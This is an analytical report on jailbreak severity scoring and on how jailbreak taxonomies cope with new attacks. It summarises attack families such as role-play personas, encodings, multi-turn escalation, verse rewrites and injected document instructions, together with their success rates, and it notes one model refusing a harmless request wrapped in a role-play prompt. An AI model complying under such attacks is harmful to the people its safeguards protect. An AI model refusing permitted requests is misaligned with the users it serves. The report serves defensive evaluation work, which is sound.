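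Experiments could directly test whether the scores on some axes are right. For capability gain, researchers could give hackers of known skill a set of tasks on a closed test network, let half of the hackers use the jailbroken model, and compare their results with those of the other half, who would use ordinary tools. If jailbreaks scored 4 helped experts no more than those scored 2, the axis would need new definitions.

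Researchers could measure discoverability by how long independent teams take to find a jailbreak. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. This suggests the technique was easy for that team to find, but its testers are specialists, so the result would be weak evidence of how easily an ordinary criminal could find it. A test of discoverability would have to include people with different levels of skill.

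Checking whether high-severity jailbreaks cause more real attacks is harder. Researchers can check EPSS predictions against a large record of attacks on software, but few attackers leave evidence of which jailbreak they used. Developers should also fix the most severe jailbreaks first. If they succeed, a CJS-4 jailbreak may cause less total harm than a CJS-2 jailbreak that stays open for months, and comparing the totals would make the scale look useless even though it had worked. Researchers would need to compare the number of attacks per day before each fix.

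### Developers as judges of their own products

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers grade the severity of flaws in their own models, often using criteria that outsiders cannot see. Developers like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing, and admitting to a serious jailbreak would undermine that claim. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers. According to the article, companies dispute the severity of FAR.AI's findings and set their own timetables for fixing them, despite the nonprofit's contacts.

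A severity scale is useful only if someone reads the reports, and when Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in October 2025 about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, the only response was an automated reply. The article also suggests that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from recording known dangers, which would give them another reason to grade a jailbreak low or leave it ungraded.

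Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the CJS scale and want other developers to adopt something similar for chemical, biological and other serious risks. They ask companies to publish criteria clear enough for an expert to apply, and to let an independent expert hear appeals. A company that overruled the expert would need its leadership's approval and would have to count the case in published statistics. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to score reports and notify every affected company, as the CERT Coordination Center has done for software flaws since 1988.

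Google has said that disclosure programs are the wrong way to deal with jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies instead on the reporting tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried Google's tools and found that they could report a single bad response but not describe a method of attack. Google's argument also seems weak on severity, since a company should assess a flaw early if it will take a long time to fix. On the CJS scale, the lack of a quick fix is a reason to raise the level.

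The rule against lowering a CJS level offers some protection against self-serving grades, but only after the axes have been scored. A developer that wanted a low level could compare the jailbreak with a broad list of existing tools, conclude that it added nothing to them, and stop at zero. Outsiders are more likely to notice this in Anthropic's cyber jailbreak program, which lets researchers publish their findings once they have agreed on the timing, than in its chemical and biological risk program, which requires a nondisclosure agreement.

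Researchers who report jailbreaks have the opposite incentive, because a higher grade can bring more money or attention. An independent scorer would therefore be a check on both sides. Comparing developers' grades with those of independent experts would also show whether self-grading is a serious problem. If developers' grades were consistently lower, that would support Barton-Cooper and Gleave's suspicion. If the two groups disagreed equally often in both directions, the cause would probably be vague criteria.

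## How the schemes cope with attacks that appeared later

Scorers can update a jailbreak's severity whenever the tools around it change, but a technique category is supposed to keep its meaning so that researchers can compare results from different years. Researchers build these categories from known attacks, and users keep finding new attacks. HackAPrompt's organizers, for example, had to add a category for a technique that contestants invented during the contest.

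### Four tests

Researchers can test in four ways whether a scheme still works on attacks that its designers had not seen.

| Test | What to measure | How a poor scheme could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of new prompts that fit no category | It has a catch-all category |
| Reliability | Agreement between coders on new prompts, compared with old ones | Coders put nearly every new prompt in one category |
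| Prediction | A trained classifier's accuracy on attack families or dates left out of its training | The test prompts are copies of training prompts |
| Stability | Whether the categories had to change | Nobody looked for attacks that do not fit |

For the coverage test, coders need the option to answer "none of these", and they should record separately any prompt that the scheme deliberately excludes. A small sample can easily miss rare prompts that fit no category. If coders find a category for all of 100 independent prompts, the true share of such prompts could still be as high as 3% (the upper 95% confidence limit). If the 100 prompts come from only ten templates, they count as only ten independent cases, and the limit rises to about 26%.

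A fair test of reliability would have the same coders label a mix of old and new prompts using an unchanged codebook. Liu and colleagues, Maple and colleagues, and *Guarding the Guardrails* give no agreement figure for technique labels, so their schemes have no baseline for measuring a drop in agreement on newer prompts.

The 2025 study *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* added five patterns to the original ten but only one group to the original three, so the broad groups were more stable than the patterns. Adding a subcategory also disrupts a scheme less than changing the boundary between categories, because most old labels stay valid.

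MLCommons used its tree unchanged in version 1.0, but this did not test the tree's stability. Maple and colleagues chose known attacks to represent the tree's categories, so they were unlikely to find one that did not fit.

Damianakis and Psounis come closer to a real test. They treat the coverage of their six classes as a hypothesis that new attacks could disprove, and they also set criteria for adding or removing a class. Each class corresponds to something an attacker can change about the text: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily a check can read it, the reason to comply, the imagined situation, or the form of the response. An attack that worked without changing any of these would count against the scheme.

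### Why random splits overstate accuracy

Researchers often test a classifier on a random 20% of their prompts after training it on the rest. Many forum prompts are edited copies of a shared template, so a random split puts copies of the same template in both sets. If a template has two copies and one is in the test set, the other is in the training set about 80% of the time. With ten copies, nearly every test prompt has another copy in the training set.

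Suppose a classifier correctly labels 99% of prompts that use templates from its training data and 60% of prompts that use other templates. If r is the share of test prompts that use a training template, the classifier's accuracy on the test set is r × 99% + (1 − r) × 60%.

| How researchers choose the test prompts | r | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At random, with ten copies of each template | About 100% | 99% |
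| From a later period, when most prompts are still old templates | 90% | 95% |
| From a later period, when half the prompts use new templates | 50% | 80% |
| By keeping all copies of a template on the same side | 0% | 60% |

The classifier is the same in every row. A company that wants to know how well a filter will work next month should use a later period, because real users repost old templates. Researchers who want to know whether the classifier has learned a technique, rather than the wording of some famous prompts, need the last row.

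Piet and colleagues tested a jailbreak detector on data from later periods over nine months, but popular templates recurred in their data. The detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. If 90% of the later jailbreaks were copies of earlier ones, and the detector still missed only 0.2% of those, it would have missed about 53% of the rest. The true share of copies could be quite different, but a study should report results for new templates separately because repeated templates can hide a high miss rate on new ones.

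### Leaving out a whole family of attacks

A harder test is to leave out a whole family of attacks. For example, researchers could remove every encoding attack from the training data and then test the classifier only on encoding attacks. A classifier that names techniques can't name this one, because it never learned the label "encoding", but researchers can still check whether it recognizes the prompts as jailbreaks. If the taxonomy is hierarchical, they can instead leave out one type of encoding and check whether the classifier puts it in the right family.

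*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) reports something close to a held-out-family experiment, though on chatbots rather than classifiers. The researchers tested attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 using 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. The paper cites evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play.

| Attack | Success on GPT-4 | Success on Claude v1.3 |
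|---|---|---|
| AIM, a popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| A "developer mode" role-play prompt | 53% | 0% |
| Many distracting instructions | 44% | 47% |
| An encoding | 34% | 38% |
| A combination of four techniques, including an encoding | 69% | 84% |

Claude's resistance to role-play did not extend to the other families of attack. At least one of the 28 attacks worked for each of the 32 requests. Claude also refused a harmless request when Wei and colleagues put it inside the role-play prompts, so it had probably learned to reject the format rather than to recognize harm. The comparison between GPT-4 and Claude is not a controlled experiment, because the models differed in many other ways and Anthropic had not published the details of Claude's training.

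Wei and colleagues also tried their three best attacks on 317 further requests, which they did not look at until they had collected the data. The strongest combination succeeded on 93% of these with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude, close to its earlier rates of 94% and 81%. Because they held out harmful requests rather than attacks, the result shows that one attack works on many requests, but not whether a defense or a category works on new attacks. "Held-out" can refer to either, so readers need to know which one the researchers left out.

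### Detecting a new attack and naming it

A model that is good at detecting jailbreaks may still be poor at identifying which kind they are. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, GPT-5 with the taxonomy detected 78% of the jailbreaks but found only 26% of the family labels, though its instructions differed between the two tests.

Suppose a filter receives 100 prompts of a new type, blocks 85, and labels most of those "role-play" because that is its closest category. Users are fairly well protected, but the developer's monthly figures show a rise in role-play attacks, and its engineers may spend their time on personas. Conversely, coders who know that every prompt they are given is a jailbreak may name the technique correctly but might have missed the same prompt among ordinary chats.

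Wei and colleagues argue that safeguards also need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that cannot decode a message cannot identify the request in it. In their tests, GPT-3.5 gave an unclear response to 91% of requests in one encoding. GPT-4 could read that encoding and complied with 34%. An existing attack can therefore become effective when models gain a new ability.

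Human coders face the same limit. They may see at a glance that a prompt is encoded, and so label its technique, without knowing what hazard it poses.

### Three attacks placed in three schemes

Trying to place three types of attack in the ten forum patterns, the Sapienza taxonomy and the MLCommons tree can show where these schemes run into trouble. The types are gradual escalation over a conversation, requests recast as verse, and instructions hidden in documents that an AI agent reads. The placements below are this report's own application of the published definitions, and none of the three research teams has checked them.

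| Attack | Ten forum patterns (2023) | Sapienza taxonomy (2025) | MLCommons tree (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual escalation | Excluded by scope | Clear fit: incremental poisoning | Excluded by scope |
| Verse | No clear fit | Ambiguous: semantic rewriting or fictional framing | Ambiguous: perturbation family, but no obvious leaf |
| Hidden instructions | Excluded by scope | Ambiguous: embedded prompting | Excluded by scope |

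This comparison is a real test of foresight only for the ten patterns, because Liu and colleagues stopped collecting prompts in April 2023. Researchers had already described escalation and hidden instructions by the time the other two schemes appeared, so for those attacks the comparison mostly tests the two schemes' scope and boundaries.

Escalation is the easiest of the later attacks to place. *Guarding the Guardrails* defines incremental poisoning as a request spread over several turns that become steadily more harmful. Liu and colleagues classified single templates, so their coders could not label whole conversations. Maple and colleagues exclude such attacks because these depend on the earlier conversation and on how the attacker adapts, which makes individual cases hard to label and test under controlled conditions.

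Jailbreaks written in verse are the hardest of the later attacks to classify. Each is a single prompt, so none of the schemes can exclude it for using more than one. The ten patterns include text continuation, but that would apply only if the model had to finish the poem. An annotator could perhaps use the broader attention-shifting group, since writing or interpreting a poem changes the apparent task.

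In the Sapienza taxonomy, semantic rewriting keeps the intent of a request but changes its wording, while fictional framing puts the request inside a joke, story or imagined scene. A request rewritten as a poem that tells a story fits both definitions. The techniques belong to different families, so coders who chose different techniques for it would disagree even at the top level of the taxonomy.

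The MLCommons perturbation family covers changes of expression that preserve meaning, so prompts rewritten as verse fit it well. They are harder to place in its subcategories. Maple and colleagues define plain paraphrase as local rewording of words or short passages, but a poem rewords the whole prompt. Their other paraphrase category is for rewording designed to be reused across prompts and models, and a coder cannot tell from one poem whether it was designed that way.

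Hidden instructions are already common enough to matter. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 prompt injections, and Google's finding that malicious ones rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The Sapienza taxonomy's embedded prompting category covers instructions concealed in code comments, data fields or uploaded files. This category fits the text of the attack, but when the target is an agent, a stranger wrote the document and the user is the victim.

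Damianakis and Psounis avoid the problem by classifying the hidden text and treating the document as the channel that delivers it. They do the same with newer attacks on agents, including false tool descriptions, instructions planted in an agent's memory and messages from one agent to another, which all use familiar methods through new channels. This keeps the scheme stable, but a developer who wants to know whether poisoned memory is more dangerous than a poisoned email has to record the channel separately.

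Of the nine placements, one is clear, four are exclusions and four are ambiguous or have no clear fit. If researchers left the exclusions out of a coverage test, they would test the MLCommons tree only on the verse attack and could claim that the tree covers it at family level. They should therefore publish the number of exclusions beside the number of misfits.

### Do categories based on a model's weakness last longer?

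The main argument for classifying attacks by why they work is that the weakness a prompt exploits may remain for years, even though attackers can change the prompt's wording in minutes. Wei and colleagues proposed the two best-known weaknesses, competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" argues that larger models will not solve either competing objectives or mismatched generalization. The conflict between objectives comes from what developers train a model to do, not from its size. Mismatched generalization could get worse as models grow, because safety training may not cover their new abilities, which attackers can then exploit.

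Wei and colleagues used the two weaknesses to design attacks as well as to sort known ones, then changed the part of each designed attack that was supposed to make it work. Asking GPT-4 to begin with compliant words worked on 22% of requests, but only 6% when the required opening was a plain greeting. Rules against the usual language of refusal worked on 25%, and reversed rules worked on 0%. With 32 requests, these are differences of five and eight successes, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, this is better evidence of validity than agreement between coders, because the theory predicted which changes would weaken the attacks.

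Researchers still use the two weaknesses as categories. For example, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses combined attacks to test mismatched generalization. But the categories are so broad that almost any attack fits them, so their continued use is only weak evidence that they are the right ones.

Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, built a fuller scheme on the same idea. They picture all the text a model learned from in its initial training as one large region. Inside it are the responses that the later safety-training data marks as helpful and those it marks as harmful. Each weakness has its own place on this map:

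- Competing objectives occur where the helpful and harmful regions overlap.
- Mismatched generalization occurs where the model has knowledge but the safety-training data does not reach.
- Lack of robustness, which they added, occurs inside the harmful region where there are too few examples, so a small change to a prompt can defeat the safeguard.

The extra category changed how some old attacks are classified. Wei and colleagues count replacing sensitive words with synonyms as mismatched generalization, while Peláez-González and colleagues count it as an attack on robustness. Attacks that make a response open with compliant words also moved. In the earlier scheme, they fall under competing objectives when the user asks for the opening, and in the later one, they fall under mismatched generalization when the attacker forces it. The newer scheme would fail a strict test of stability because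 it kept the names of the weaknesses but changed which attacks fall under them.

Coders are also unlikely to settle such cases by reading prompts, because to separate mismatched generalization from lack of robustness they would need to know whether the safety-training data contained no similar examples or too few. Companies rarely publish that data. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, they could confirm their own hypotheses only indirectly.

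### The cost of a "mixed" category

Peláez-González and colleagues have a fourth category, "mixed", for any attack that exploits two or more weaknesses. They list ten published text attacks of this kind and show which weaknesses each one exploits.

| Weaknesses combined | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Competing objectives and lack of robustness | 3 |
| Mismatched generalization and lack of robustness | 3 |
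| Competing objectives and mismatched generalization | 2 |
| All three | 2 |

If each attack had three yes-or-no labels instead, competing objectives would gain seven attacks, mismatched generalization seven and lack of robustness eight. Recording only "mixed" loses this information. The loss matters because Peláez-González and colleagues consider mixed attacks the most persistent threat, yet developers can learn less about what to fix from this category than from any other.

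They do not report testing whether independent coders would agree on the mixed category. Agreement could well be poor, since a coder who notices one weakness and a coder who notices two would choose different categories. With separate labels, the two would at least agree on the weakness they both saw. Maple and colleagues judge that the scheme meets only one of their six requirements for a benchmark taxonomy, though it was not designed as one and covers attacks on images as well as text.

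The problem persists in *JailBound* (2026), which has a "compositional / hybrid" category for attacks whose parts look harmless alone but produce a jailbreak together. A new combination is easy to place in this category, but its placement does not show whether it resembles earlier ones.

### Sorting attacks by how someone produced them

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts 17 attacks by whether the attacker changes the harmful question and, if so, how they obtain the new prompt. It does not sort them by the prompt's wording or by the weakness the attack exploits.

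| Category | Source of the attack | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Human-based | A jailbreak prompt found online | 3 |
| Obfuscation-based | An encoding, translation or other disguise | 4 |
| Heuristic-based | An algorithm that mutates or searches, usually starting from a human-written prompt | 3 |
| Feedback-based | Repeated revision guided by scores or the model's internal signals | 4 |
| Fine-tuning-based | Another model trained to write jailbreaks | 2 |
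| Generation-parameter-based | The original question, with different settings for producing the response | 1 |

Chu and colleagues tested the attacks on nine models with 160 questions, then against eight defenses. Attacks that started from human-written prompts often had high success rates but were easy to stop. One defense reduced the success rate of LAA, a heuristic-based attack that had averaged 87%, to zero. Two feedback-based attacks still succeeded more than 15% of the time with all eight defenses in place. Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, since prompts derived from the same few originals resemble one another. Classifying attacks by how they are produced may therefore help predict whether a defense will work on future prompts.

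The results also show that an old attack can still work on a newer model. AIM, a forum prompt from 2023, never worked on Llama 3 but worked on every question with the newer DeepSeek-V3. Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 39% of the same questions without any jailbreak, so it had probably learned to recognize the AIM template and refuse any question that came with it.

However, the scheme is nearly useless for crowd-sourced prompts. All 78 prompts that Liu and colleagues collected would be classified as human-based, and so would almost any new jailbreak posted on a forum. Coders also often cannot tell from a prompt's text how it was produced.

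The schemes can classify the same attack differently. Wei and colleagues tested a combination of four techniques that exploits both of the weaknesses they identified. It would be "mixed" in the 2025 scheme built on their work, but Chu and colleagues class it as obfuscation-based. An MLCommons coder would have to decide which part is dominant or leave the attack out. Each of these choices is reasonable under the scheme's rules, but a developer could not compare the resulting totals.

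### Broad categories and what they tell

A scheme with the single category "jailbreak" would pass three of the four tests. Every new jailbreak would fit it, coders would always agree on the label, and nobody would need to change it. Because vague schemes can pass these three tests, researchers also need to measure how informative the labels are, such as by checking whether attacks in the same category have similar success rates or can be stopped by the same defense.

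*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks (those spread over several messages), puts 5,796 prompts under "multi-turn escalation" and 34 under "obfuscation and encoding". The larger category barely narrows down the type of attack, since the whole benchmark consists of multi-turn attacks. A new form of escalation would fit this category immediately, but developers would learn almost nothing about the attack from the label.

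Narrow categories are harder to keep current. If a benchmark had a category for one particular persona, the prompts in it would probably behave alike, but next year's persona would need a new category. A hierarchy that groups narrow categories into broader families is a compromise, but the verse attack shows that it works only if coders can agree on which family an attack belongs to.

### Attacks that nobody publishes

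All these tests depend on having new attacks to classify, and the most effective ones may be missing. Wei and colleagues left out the prompts for their strongest attacks and described only how they had built them. Maple and colleagues also withheld theirs, although they used only known techniques. Attackers, too, have reason to keep their jailbreaks secret, since published ones are easier to fix.

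Public samples probably make taxonomies look more complete than they are. Withheld attacks are more likely than famous ones to use an unfamiliar method, and coders cannot record an attack as a misfit if they never see it. Some evidence suggests that public test sets are unrepresentative in this way. Damianakis and Psounis found that contestants in LLMail-Inject, who could adapt their attacks as they went, favored methods that common benchmarks under-represent.

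A developer that receives private jailbreak reports could help test a public taxonomy without revealing any attacks. Two people could classify the reports with the taxonomy, and the developer could then publish the number of reports, the share that fitted no category and how closely the two coders agreed. This would give outsiders their first two tests of the taxonomy on attacks they are not allowed to see.
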